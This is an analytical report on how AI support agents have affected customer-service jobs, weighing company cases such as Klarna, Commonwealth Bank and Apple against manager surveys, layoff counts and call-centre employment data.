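The evidence from Microsoft is a single savings figure. In July 2025 Judson Althoff, then the company's chief commercial officer, told employees in a presentation that AI had saved more than $500 million in Microsoft's call centres the previous year, and that both customers and employees had become more satisfied. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) bases this account on one anonymous person who described the presentation. Other outlets repeated the figure but cited Bloomberg, so their reports don't confirm it independently.

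Nobody has published how many jobs Microsoft's $500 million saving represents. If it all came from wages, at the US median for customer service representatives, it would equal about 12,600 jobs. At the $20,100 in annual revenue per worker at Philippine outsourcers, it would equal about 25,000. But Microsoft may also have counted savings from shorter calls, lower turnover, or avoided hiring as its business grew. If the saving came entirely from avoided hiring, its support workforce could have stayed the same size.

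The figure is only weakly linked to the layoffs Microsoft had announced the week before, which were to cut nearly 4% of its workforce. *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise* (Ford and Day, 2025) reports that in the previous round, in May, software engineers were by far the largest group to receive notices in Washington, the company's home state. According to a Reuters report carried by Allwork.Space, Microsoft made the July cuts to rein in costs while spending heavily on AI infrastructure. Spending on AI can therefore lead to layoffs even where no software does the work of the people laid off.

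The caution about Salesforce also applies to Microsoft, which sells AI software for customer service. Althoff was at least speaking to colleagues rather than customers, but he ran Microsoft's sales organization, and executives want to persuade employees too.

### Allianz Partners and Workday

Allianz Partners, the travel insurance and assistance arm of the German insurer Allianz, has less to gain from promoting AI because it sells insurance, not AI. A source told Reuters in November 2025 that the company planned to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs over the next 12 to 18 months, mainly in call centres. It had 22,600 employees at the time, about 14,000 of whom handled enquiries and claims by phone, according to the report in Business Recorder.

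Tomas Kunzmann, the chief executive, confirmed the range in July 2026 and said the cuts would fall across Europe. Reuters' *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs due to increasing AI use* (2026) also attributes the reason to him. The company expects people to leave through severance agreements, early retirement and similar arrangements, and it has made voluntary offers in Spain, France, Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries. *Allianz unit to cut as many as 1,800 jobs* (Kahl, 2026) reports that Kunzmann said the company had spent six months negotiating with works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees. The numbers carry more weight than a remark on a podcast because employees' representatives had months to question the plan.

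If all the job cuts fell on phone staff, Allianz Partners would cut far less than Salesforce's 44%, only 11–13% of them. Many call centres lose a larger share than that each year without paying severance. Allianz Partners has to offer it, which suggests that its workers seldom quit. A European employer with stable staff may therefore find it slower and more expensive to turn AI's time savings into lower costs.

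The public reports don't say which AI systems the company uses or how many calls they resolve, and the planned cuts are not yet complete. The employees who accept a voluntary offer to leave may not be the ones whose work the software can do, which could leave gaps the company has to fill. Its Australian arm is trying to grow and has no plans to cut jobs, according to *Allianz Partners Australia charts growth strategy as Europe cuts 1,800 jobs* (Wood, 2026).

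Workday, which sells software for personnel and finance departments, announced in February 2026 that it would cut about 2% of its workforce. Most of the jobs were "non-revenue generating" ones in its Global Customer Operations team. In its regulatory filing, which Boardroom Alpha reproduces, Workday said it wanted to better match people to its highest priorities. The link to AI comes from the press. Bloomberg's *Workday to Cut About 400 Employees Focused on Customer Support* (2026) described the cut in the context of companies rethinking their staffing in the age of AI. That explanation may well be right, but Workday didn't give it in the filing. The filing is a good source for the size of the cut and its cost, an estimated $135 million in charges, but a poor one for the cause, because a company can describe almost any layoff as a matter of priorities.

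### What a company case can establish

A case study can establish that a company is able to run its support with fewer people if it shows that the team shrank, that customers still got help of similar quality, and that the company didn't just pass the work to someone else. Salesforce comes closest to meeting these conditions, if we accept its own figures for staff and satisfaction. Such cases are useful because experiments lasting a few days or weeks can't show whether a company can manage with a smaller team for a year.

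The Salesforce case can't establish that AI caused the cuts, because we can't observe how many support workers the company would employ today without Agentforce. The closest comparison is ServiceNow, a rival that sells software for running IT departments and other office services. Observers quoted by Mitchell say that AI there deflected 75% of support queries while headcount stayed steady. Salesforce's resolution rate and ServiceNow's deflection rate aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that managers' goals matter as much as the software's capabilities. ServiceNow's figures deserve the same caution as Salesforce's, since it also sells AI.

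We also can't tell how common such cuts are by counting published cases. Companies that want to impress investors or sell AI have a reason to announce cuts, but a company that lets its support team shrink through attrition may never mention it, and one whose AI project disappointed has little reason to publicise that. Because both job losses and failures can go unreported, we don't know whether the published cases make lasting cuts look more or less common than they are.

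A company's own headcount also leaves out outsourced support workers. If a company cuts 500 of its own support workers and pays an outsourcer for 400 more, it can report a reduction of 500 although only 100 fewer people are doing the work. Headcount can also miss job losses, as at Commonwealth Bank, where the jobs cut were an outsourcer's.

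## Companies that reversed, softened or shelved support cuts

Klarna is the best-known company to have cut back on human support because of AI and then started hiring people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew a much smaller cut within weeks of announcing it, and Apple shelved a large cut it had never announced. All three still use AI to answer customers.

| Company | Reduction planned or made | What the company did next | Its AI afterwards |
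|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | About 700 of 3,000 outsourced positions | Began hiring people again in 2025 | Does more work than before |
| Commonwealth Bank | 45 jobs | Withdrew the cut in August 2025 | Resolved almost nine in ten chats by May 2026 |
| Apple | About 5,000 jobs | Put the plan on hold in 2026 | Still answers the US and Canadian phone line |

### Klarna's 700 workers

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, introduced an AI assistant in early 2024 to answer customers' chats, using OpenAI's technology. According to Klarna's press release of 27 February 2024, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's support chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time support workers, customers were just as satisfied, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that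 year.

The figure of 700 caused confusion because Klarna had laid off about that many of its own employees in 2022, a match that many people noticed, according to HubSpot's *What Klarna’s AI Assistant Accomplished*. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told CBS News that the two events were unrelated (*Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*). He said the 2022 layoffs followed a change in investor sentiment and included no support workers, because Klarna bought all its customer support from outsourcers. By his account, Klarna had needed about 3,000 of their workers on average, and by the time of the interview it needed a little over 2,000.

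The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many outsourced workers Klarna could do without, and we don't know how many people lost their jobs. HubSpot reports that Klarna said it used four or five large suppliers with more than 650,000 employees in total. At typical call-centre turnover rates, companies of that size replace far more than 700 people a month, so they could have moved Klarna's workers to other clients.

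The assistant's share of the chats was also much larger than its share of the work. It handled two-thirds of the chats but did the work of 700 of the 3,000 workers, less than a quarter. Some of the 3,000 presumably answered phone calls and emails, which the two-thirds figure excludes, and the assistant probably took the quicker chats. Someone who assumed that two-thirds of the workers would leave would have overestimated the effect almost threefold.

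Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. That is about $57,000 for each of the 700 workers, nearly three times what Philippine outsourcers take in per worker. Klarna may have been buying much of its support in more expensive countries, since it serves customers in many European languages. Siemiatkowski put the cost of deploying the assistant at $2–3 million, according to HubSpot, though it isn't clear whether that included the ongoing cost of using OpenAI's model.

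### How much of the saving came from the assistant

Klarna's support costs were already falling before the assistant existed. According to Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, customer service and operations cost the company $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The assistant could explain most or all of the $37 million drop in 2024, but not the $47 million drop in 2023. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna already had an AI tool that helped support staff work faster, so AI may have contributed to the earlier drop too.

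Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022 to 3,422 two years later, according to the share-sale filing that Banking Dive summarises. The company gave AI as a reason. Morningstar's *Klarna Group PLC* now lists 2,831 employees. Most of the decline since 2023 came from attrition, and Computer Weekly also says staff left that way. People often mention the halving of Klarna's workforce together with its chatbot, but if Siemiatkowski was right that the support workers were all at outsourcers, these departures were in other kinds of work and are almost no evidence about customer support.

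Klarna's support workers weren't on its staff, more than 2,000 of them stayed, and part of the saving came earlier, so "Klarna replaced its support staff with AI" is a poor description of what happened.

### What Klarna reversed in 2025

In May 2025 Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had gone "too far" in automating customer service, according to Contrary Research. CX Dive (2025) reports that Klarna began hiring support workers again and said customers should always be able to speak to a person. Klarna was looking for people who could offer "empathy, expertise, and real conversations".

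In the same month, Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had held steady and that support cost 19 cents per transaction, down from 32 cents two years earlier. Average satisfaction can hold steady while some customers get much worse help. If 90 customers in 100 have easy questions and are as happy as before, while the other ten lower their ratings from 4 to 3 out of 5, the average falls by only 0.1. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that Klarna's AI was handling the high-volume, simple requests, and that satisfaction generally doesn't change when a company automates those.

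Klarna tested on-demand human support instead of returning to its old way of staffing. Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes how the company recruited support workers from among its customers, who could log in when demand was high. Siemiatkowski wanted people to provide a VIP service while AI answered the easy questions. CX Dive gives no number of hires, and an on-demand team can be useful to customers with far fewer than the 700 positions that the assistant had made unnecessary.

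The assistant's workload grew. On an earnings call in November 2025, six months after the admission, Siemiatkowski said it was doing the work of 853 full-time workers and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). The assistant's share of enquiries was two-thirds in May 2025, the same as in its first month. Klarna was growing quickly, so the assistant may simply have been answering more of the same kinds of questions.

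Klarna's accounts do show a change during 2025, though. Support costs were still falling in the first quarter, but by the third they were rising:

| Period | Customer service and operations | Same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $51 million | $57 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $53 million | $44 million |
| First half of 2026 | $112 million | $102 million |

The third-quarter figures come from Klarna's results release of November 2025, and the 2026 figures from its interim accounts (2026). The new hires may explain part of the rise, but Klarna reports their cost in the same line as payments to outsourcers, the cost of the AI and other operations.

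Growth could also explain most of the rise. In the second quarter of 2026, support costs were 14% higher than a year earlier, while the value of purchases through Klarna rose by 18% and revenue by 27%, according to Klarna's second-quarter release (2026). The company was processing 3.8 million transactions a day, which puts support at roughly 17 cents per transaction, slightly less than in early 2025. At the pace of the first half, Klarna will spend about $224 million on customer service and operations in 2026, less than in 2023, when it was a much smaller business. Its revenue growth has since slowed to 12% in the third quarter, according to Retail-News' *Payment* (2026), so the cost per transaction could start rising if support costs keep growing at the same rate.

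Klarna made it easier to reach a person but kept both the assistant and most of the saving, so "Klarna reversed course" is incomplete too. Ravindran and colleagues use Klarna as their example of "quality-driven reversion", in which a company rolls back or redesigns automation because the quality is too low, and "redesign" seems to describe Klarna's case better than "roll back".

### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

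In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 jobs in a customer-service team because a new AI "voice bot" was answering calls. Campbell's *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (2025) reports that they were among 90 jobs the bank planned to cut. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) reports that the bank argued it was "automating simple queries". The bank also said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

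The workers' union, the Finance Sector Union, disagreed. Its *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. When the bank wouldn't share its call figures, the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank withdrew the cut on 21 August.

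Both sides could have been right about the calls. If a bot takes 2,000 calls a week off a team but other customers make 3,000 more, the team is busier than before. Overtime is good evidence of a busier team because a bank has little reason to pay for it when its workers are idle. But the detailed account of what happened on the phones comes from the union, which was campaigning to save the jobs. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* also attributes it to the union.

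Even if calls had fallen by 2,000 a week, that probably would not have made 45 people unnecessary. If a call takes 10 minutes and each worker has 1,200 productive hours a year, as in the earlier worked example, the drop would free about 14 workers. To free 45, the calls would have had to take about 31 minutes each, which is a long time for a simple query. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, or had other reasons for wanting a smaller team.

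CBA said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs "were not redundant", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. It also confirmed the error to Information Age, as reported in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The bank apologised and let the affected workers keep their jobs, move to another job at the bank or leave.

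Under Australian law, a redundancy is genuine only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. An employer that pays overtime for the same work would have trouble showing that.

Politics may also have played a part. The reversal coincided with a government meeting on economic reform where unions were pressing for tighter rules on AI, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. Julia Angrisano, the union's national secretary, accused the bank of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation".

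Despite the reversal, the bank automated most of its chats, and the resulting job losses fell on outsourced contractors in Johannesburg. The union had protected 45 Australian jobs, but contractors in South Africa can get little help from Australia's Fair Work Commission.

### Apple's shelved plan

Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported in September 2026 that Apple had considered laying off about 5,000 employees of AppleCare, its support operation. According to MacRumors' *Apple Reportedly Planned to Replace 5,000 Support Employees With AI* (2026), Apple believed AI could take over some of their phone and web work, but it has put the plan on hold indefinitely. Other outlets also relied on Gurman's report, so they don't confirm it independently.

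Apple was already using the software by then. In August, a generative AI assistant began answering its support line in the United States and Canada, according to MacRumors' *1-800-APL-CARE Now Connects You With AI Assistant Instead of Human* (2026). The assistant can give step-by-step instructions for fixing a product, and it transfers callers to a person if it can't help or if they ask for one.

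We don't know why Apple stopped. Tech Times UK's *Apple Considered Replacing 5,000 Support Staff With AI* (2026) gives reliability, customer experience and cost as possible reasons, but no evidence for any of them. Apple drew up the plan over the summer, and John Ternus replaced Tim Cook as chief executive on 1 September. In the blog post *AI AppleCare*, software developer Tsai (2026) wonders whether Ternus was reversing one of Cook's ideas. Ternus has been cutting managers and budgets, according to Constantin (2026), *Apple’s new CEO cuts managers and budgets, Bloomberg reports*, so if he did reverse it, it wasn't because he dislikes cutting costs. Apple may just want more than a few weeks of results from the phone line before it decides, which would be consistent with the plan being "on hold". I wouldn't count Apple as a company that tried to replace its workers and failed.

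### Why companies change their minds

Managers can easily misjudge how many contacts will reach their workers. They can see immediately how many contacts an AI support agent handles, and that number looks like a reduction in work. It takes longer to find out whether those customers call again, or whether they would have called at all without the bot. Commonwealth Bank announced its cut soon after introducing the bot, so it had little time to learn either.

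The contacts that remain can be the ones on which customers most need good help. Klarna's search for "empathy" and "expertise" suggests that it had this problem. At Apple, the problem predates the new phone assistant. Tsai writes that customers with difficult problems eventually find that nobody in support can help them, even when the fix seems to be a simple database correction. Giving workers more authority might help these customers more than either AI or additional staff. Tsai also quotes a commenter who jokes that Apple could do without the 5,000 workers if it spent another six months fixing its software before releasing it. Products with fewer faults do need less support of any kind.

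Labour law affects which cuts a company has to defend. Commonwealth Bank had to justify its decision to a union that could take it to a tribunal. Klarna only had to buy less from its suppliers, so Siemiatkowski could truthfully say that no one at Klarna was laid off as a result. This may be why the bank backed down within weeks, while Klarna took more than a year to change its approach and did so because of quality.

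Publicity makes both the cuts and the reversals look more dramatic. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna published its figures to warn policymakers about what was coming. But Klarna was also preparing to sell shares, so it benefited from looking efficient, and it was still promoting its AI savings to investors when it promised customers more human contact. It probably exaggerated a different part of the truth to each audience. A company that had said nothing in 2024 could have hired the same people in 2025 without anyone calling it a reversal.

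### Do the reversals show that AI can't do the work?

These reversals are weak evidence that AI can't do support work at all. Klarna's assistant did more work after the company's admission than before it, and Commonwealth Bank went on to automate most of its chats. Both companies had misjudged how many people they still needed, or which customers needed them.

The early cases are also out of date. A company introducing an assistant today would start with far better models than Klarna had in early 2024, so a failure from that time is weak evidence of what AI can do now.

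Better models wouldn't fix everything that went wrong, such as Commonwealth Bank's staffing estimate. Some customers want a person even if the software could solve their problem, and a model can't grant a refund that the company's rules forbid. Such limits may have mattered at Klarna, where the assistant's reported share of enquiries stayed at two-thirds between February 2024 and May 2025, even though models improved a great deal. Klarna may have chosen to leave the rest to people, or it may not have given the assistant the access it needed to do more.

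The number of reversals is a poor guide to the number of jobs that come back. Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut support staff because of AI will rehire, but a company that cuts 700 positions and refills 50 could count as one of them. Some reversals will also go unnoticed, because a company can ask its outsourcer for more workers.

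## Surveys of managers and counts of announced layoffs

A survey can give a better idea than published cases of how common AI-driven cuts are, because managers at many companies answer the same questions, including managers at companies that announced nothing. A layoff count adds up the cuts that employers announce. Both depend on employers' own explanations of their decisions.

### What support managers told Gartner

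Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders around the world about staffing in September and October 2025. It published the results in stages, and each release gave a different impression. In early December, Gartner (2025) stressed that only 20% had cut support workers because of AI. Two weeks later, Gartner's *Customer Service and Support Leaders Must Prioritize Blending Human Strengths* (2025) reported that over 80% expected to have fewer support workers within 18 months. In April, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff.

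| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had already cut support workers because of AI | 20% |
| Had stable staffing while serving more customers | 55% |
| Were hiring for new AI-related jobs | 42% |
| Expected to cut support workers within 18 months | Over 80% |
| Had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs, up to March 2027 | 31% |
| Were reducing staff gradually through attrition | 63% |
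| Were adding tasks to support workers' jobs | 85% |
| Were moving support workers into new roles | 75% |

The 31% includes both companies that had laid people off because of AI and companies whose managers only intended to. Any company that had already done so should also be among the 20% that had cut staff because of AI, so at least 11 of the 31 percentage points must be companies that only planned layoffs. The share that had laid anyone off was probably well below 20%, since some of the companies that cut staff will have done so through attrition.

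The 63% is harder to reconcile with the 20%. If nearly two-thirds of companies were already shrinking their teams through attrition, most of them can't have been attributing the reductions to AI. The 63% may also include companies that only planned reductions, as the layoff figure does.

A company can redesign some support jobs while eliminating others, although Gartner presents the 85% as a sign that companies are redesigning jobs instead of eliminating them. If 85% were adding tasks and more than 80% expected to cut staff, at least 65% must have been in both groups. The 85% would also include a company where support workers' jobs grew because colleagues left.

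AI may also have affected employment among the 55% with stable staffing. A company that serves more customers with the same number of workers has avoided hiring, but its managers have no job losses to report.

Gartner surveyed another 275 leaders in July and August 2026, according to the French-language article *Bien que l'on s'attende à ce que l'IA entraîne une réduction*. *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of them had cut support workers because of AI, by an average of 16.7%. If those companies were about as large as the rest, AI-attributed cuts removed roughly 3.5% of all support jobs at the surveyed companies. Salesforce's 44% cut is far above the 16.7% average, and the 11–13% planned at Allianz Partners is much closer to it.

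The share of companies that had cut staff barely changed in the roughly ten months between the surveys, although most leaders in the first survey had expected to cut. But with samples of this size, chance could hide a rise of about seven percentage points, and the 18 months don't end until spring 2027.

Managers may also misjudge the cause of a job cut. In the 2025 survey, 91% said their executives were pressing them to introduce AI, which gives them a reason to attribute the cut to AI when their team shrinks.

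Other surveys give much higher figures because their respondents and questions differ. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026), a compilation of layoffs and surveys, describes a Gartner study of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. All the companies were testing or using AI agents or similar automation, and about 80% had reduced their workforce. That figure doesn't contradict the 20% because it covers all kinds of staff at companies chosen for their use of AI. Gartner found no correlation between the reductions and a better return on the investment.

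### A forecast that companies will rehire

In February, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed support cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Gartner had no data showing that half of these companies had already rehired anyone.

Gartner gave two reasons for its forecast. Kathy Ross, one of its analysts, said that broader economic conditions had influenced most of the recent cuts, and her colleague Emily Potosky said that AI wasn't mature enough to replace people's expertise, empathy and judgment. These reasons are somewhat at odds. Companies that cut staff because business was weak may rehire when it recovers, however good the AI is. But if they rehire because AI is still too immature, the forecast becomes less likely to hold as models improve.

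It will also be difficult to check, because someone would have to decide whether a person hired to review an AI support agent's answers does "similar" work to the support worker who used to write them. Former support staff at Salesforce now do such reviews, and their work could be judged similar or not.

In a separate October forecast covering all kinds of staff, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees they dismiss and replace with AI, often at a higher cost. Because this forecast counts employees, it implies that the other 70% will not be rehired. Both forecasts could come true if many companies each rehire a few people. The October forecast applies only if employers don't overhaul their workforce planning, a subject on which Gartner sells advice.

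### How Challenger builds its count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28% (Human Resources Director, *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May*, 2026). From January to November, they named AI as a reason for 142,393 of 692,510 cuts, about 21%.

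AI's share of announced job cuts was only 4.5% in 2025, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). Part of the increase comes from a change in the total, which in 2025 included 293,753 cuts that Challenger attributed to DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Without those cuts, AI's share that year would have been 6%. The increase is still large, and the number of AI-attributed cuts has more than doubled.

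The number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI varied widely from month to month, falling from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and then rising to nearly 21,000 in November. Companies kept using AI through the autumn, and the share of American workplaces that use it rose to 25% in the latest Census Bureau survey, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count depends on when a few large employers announce cuts, so it can't show how fast AI is taking over work.

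In November, Procter & Gamble, which is based in Ohio, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 and named AI among the reasons. Announced cuts in Ohio rose to 15,790 that month, from 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger counted these cuts under AI, one manufacturer's plans through 2030, mostly for jobs making and moving goods, may make up more than half of November's AI total.

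Challenger also has to simplify employers' explanations. In its 2025 table, the cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the year's total, so each cut is counted under only one reason. Uber gave three reasons for its cut in community operations, but a count like Challenger's would attribute either all or none of those job losses to AI.

### Goldman Sachs's 208,000

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs put AI-attributed layoffs at 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026. According to Lichtenberg, they include a cut only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, complains that the bank hasn't shown how it counts them.

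Challenger's total up to October was about 193,000, only 7% lower than Goldman's, and the two figures for October itself are almost identical. The two counts probably include many of the same announcements, so Goldman's adds little independent confirmation.

We can't tell from either count how many support workers lost their jobs. Challenger sorts cuts by the employer's industry, so it would list an insurer's call-centre workers under insurance and a bank's under finance. It puts outsourcers under "Services", with cleaning and staffing firms. Goldman published its figure as a single total. Goldman also lists customer service among the fields where it sees AI holding back employment, but that is a judgment about employment in the field, not a count of layoffs.

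If all 208,000 people laid off had been American customer service representatives, they would amount to 7% of the roughly 3 million people in that occupation in 2022. The real share must be much smaller because, according to Founder Reports, most AI-attributed layoffs are in the technology industry, which also employs many programmers, salespeople and managers.

### Cuts that the counts wrongly credit to AI

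Investors look more favorably on a company that says AI is making it more efficient than on one that says it overhired or has weak sales. According to Founder Reports, nearly six in ten companies admit to attributing layoffs or hiring slowdowns to AI when the real reason was financial. The figure is second-hand and may depend heavily on the question's wording, but it is unusual for companies to admit this at all.

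Some employers cut jobs to help pay for AI, even though no AI does the work of the people they cut. Potosky told Gartner (2026) in March that companies were cutting support workers "to fund AI" and not because it was fully ready to take over. *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments* (Woollacott, 2026) also reports Gartner research showing that many companies pay for AI projects this way. Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, said of layoffs generally in April that the money for those roles is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces the individual jobs.

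Such a company is telling the truth when it names AI as the reason. But if it cuts support workers before the software can do their work, customers wait longer or the remaining staff work harder, and the company may have to rehire.

Lists of layoffs can introduce further errors. Founder Reports' table of AI job losses includes up to 55,000 at the British telecoms company BT, although according to the same entry, BT's former chief executive attributed only about 10,000 of them to digitisation, automation and AI. The table also includes 700 lost jobs at Klarna, but that figure was an estimate of how much outsourced work Klarna's AI assistant could do.

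Finally, employers achieve many announced cuts through attrition or early retirement and drop others altogether, according to Haver's *Challenger Layoffs Remained High* (2009). Even so, Haver found a correlation of −0.67 between announced cuts and changes in US payroll employment over the previous ten years. Announcements are therefore informative about the job market as a whole, but that doesn't make employers' stated reasons for the cuts reliable.

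### Job losses that the counts miss

Employers also have reasons not to mention AI. Commonwealth Bank faced a tribunal case and weeks of bad publicity after it tried to replace 45 people with a voice bot. Another employer could make the same cut and call it restructuring, which was the stated reason for 133,611 American job cuts in 2025. Challenger listed another 20,219 under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", which would raise that year's AI total by 37% if included.

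Companies can leave out a lot when they give reasons for job cuts. Challenger recorded only 20 cuts under international relocation in 2025. American companies surely moved more jobs abroad than that, but few want to announce it.

Lichtenberg notes that Goldman's count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises, and teams that shrink as people leave. The last of these, attrition, is probably the largest omission for support work because turnover is high. In Gartner's 2025 survey, twice as many leaders reported attrition as reported making or planning layoffs.

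Job cuts from cancelled outsourcing contracts are also easy to miss. If an American buyer ends a contract with an American outsourcer, the cuts may appear under "Contract Loss", with no indication that the buyer had bought an AI support agent. If the outsourcer's workers are in Manila, a count of cuts by US-based employers generally excludes them. Challenger says that companies under pressure usually cut outside suppliers before their own staff, so these job losses may come early.

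The errors don't cancel out predictably, and their balance probably differs between occupations. Technology companies that sell AI have strong reasons to advertise it when they lay off programmers or managers. Support workers are more likely to leave without being replaced, to work for an outsourcer or to live abroad, so the counts probably miss more AI-related job losses among them than they wrongly include.

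### Is AI an excuse, or is the effect in hiring?

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, says of claims that AI is replacing workers en masse that "we are not seeing that in the labor data". Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), which quotes her, adds that an AI plan looks like ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't specify which work will change. Total announced cuts fell by 41% in the first eleven months of 2026, even as employers attributed more of them to AI. If AI were causing a wave of additional layoffs, we might expect the total to rise, although the end of the federal cuts accounts for much of the fall.

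This is a good argument against using the layoff counts to claim that AI is replacing workers across the economy. It is weaker for customer support, because the loss of a tenth of American support jobs, about 300,000, would be hard to see in national employment figures.

The main reply is that AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs. According to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), Goldman's economists wrote in August that AI's drag on hiring was "clearly visible" in employment data, though limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. By late October, Goldman was reporting in a memo that the effect had spread beyond technology to fields including finance, telecoms and administrative services. In a February survey of nearly 1,000 American business leaders, cited by Founder Reports, 21% said their companies had already frozen entry-level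 hiring because of AI.

Both sides could be right. Companies may be using AI as an excuse for many of the layoffs they announce, and AI may also be reducing the number of people they hire.

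## Employment records for support workers

Unlike layoff counts, employment records reflect the jobs lost when companies don't replace people who leave. Support employment has been falling worldwide and in the United States, while the Philippine industry reports growth. It is much harder to tell how much of the decline is due to AI.

### A worldwide decline since 2023

By mid-2026, worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October. Revelio sells workforce data and has quarterly estimates going back to 2009. Headcount grew through the recessions of 2009 and 2020 but has fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, the only such falls in the data. The most recent drop was the steepest.

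No government counts the world's call-centre workers, so Revelio Labs has to estimate their number. It relies mainly on online professional profiles, where people list their employers, job titles and dates, and it adjusts for workers who have no profile or are slow to update one. Companies' annual reports aren't much use as a check because, as Revelio points out, they typically leave out contingent workers, who can be most of a company's workforce.

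The direction of the trend is more reliable than the exact figure. New hires who haven't listed their jobs yet make recent headcount look too low, and people who have left without updating their profiles make it look too high. Both errors are largest in the newest quarter, so that quarter's record drop could shrink or grow as people update their profiles. These errors are unlikely to explain two years of decline, since most people who changed jobs in 2024 have had time to update theirs.

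In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount rose along with other office and administrative jobs before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, call-centre headcount has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has continued to grow, so a general slump in office work doesn't explain the change.

The same comparison would tell us less about the United States, where white-collar employment is weak in general. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country is 1.5 million white-collar jobs short of its pre-pandemic trend, more because of slower hiring than because of layoffs.

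Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries. Goldman Sachs, using different data, also found slower job growth since late 2022 in industries exposed to AI, notably call centres. In *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다*, an article on the Korean news site Newsway, 이윤구 (2026) reports that the pattern was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States. Companies in rich countries have the most to gain from replacing support workers with software or moving the work abroad, because they pay those workers the most.

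Most people who leave call centres in middle-income countries don't move up. Revelio finds that 10.8% of those who change jobs go into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product), or software and data work, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. These figures cover only people who found another job and listed it, so the average outcome for everyone who left is probably worse.

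### Growth in the Philippines

The Philippine trade association IBPAP counted about 60,000 more contact-centre and business-process workers in 2025 than in 2024, an increase of 3.7%. It expects employment in the wider outsourcing industry to rise from about 1.9 million at the end of 2025 to 1.96 million a year later (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Apollo economist Torsten Slok used the association's figures to show that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million (Rogelberg).

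The Philippines' support workforce is small enough to grow while the world total falls. Sellers cites an estimate by the research firm Cavell that 15.3 million people worked in contact centres worldwide in 2025. If Revelio's data cover roughly the same workers, the 5.3% decline they show amounts to about 800,000 jobs, more than ten times the number the Philippines added in 2025.

Offshoring can explain why employment falls in rich countries and rises in the Philippines, but it can't easily explain a fall in the world total. If a company closes a call centre in Ohio and hires the same number of people in Manila, the total doesn't change. Revelio might still record a decline if Filipino workers are less likely than Americans to have online profiles and it adjusts too little for this, because it would then undercount the new jobs in Manila.

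Differing definitions probably explain more of the conflict. Slok's figure of 2 million "call center" workers covers the whole Philippine outsourcing industry, and even the narrower category that grew by 60,000 includes other office work. Customer-support employment could have stagnated or shrunk in 2025 while that other work expanded.

Revelio's count was falling throughout 2025, so the different dates don't resolve the conflict. For most of the ten years of growth that Slok cites, companies had no language models that could answer customers, which weakens his argument.

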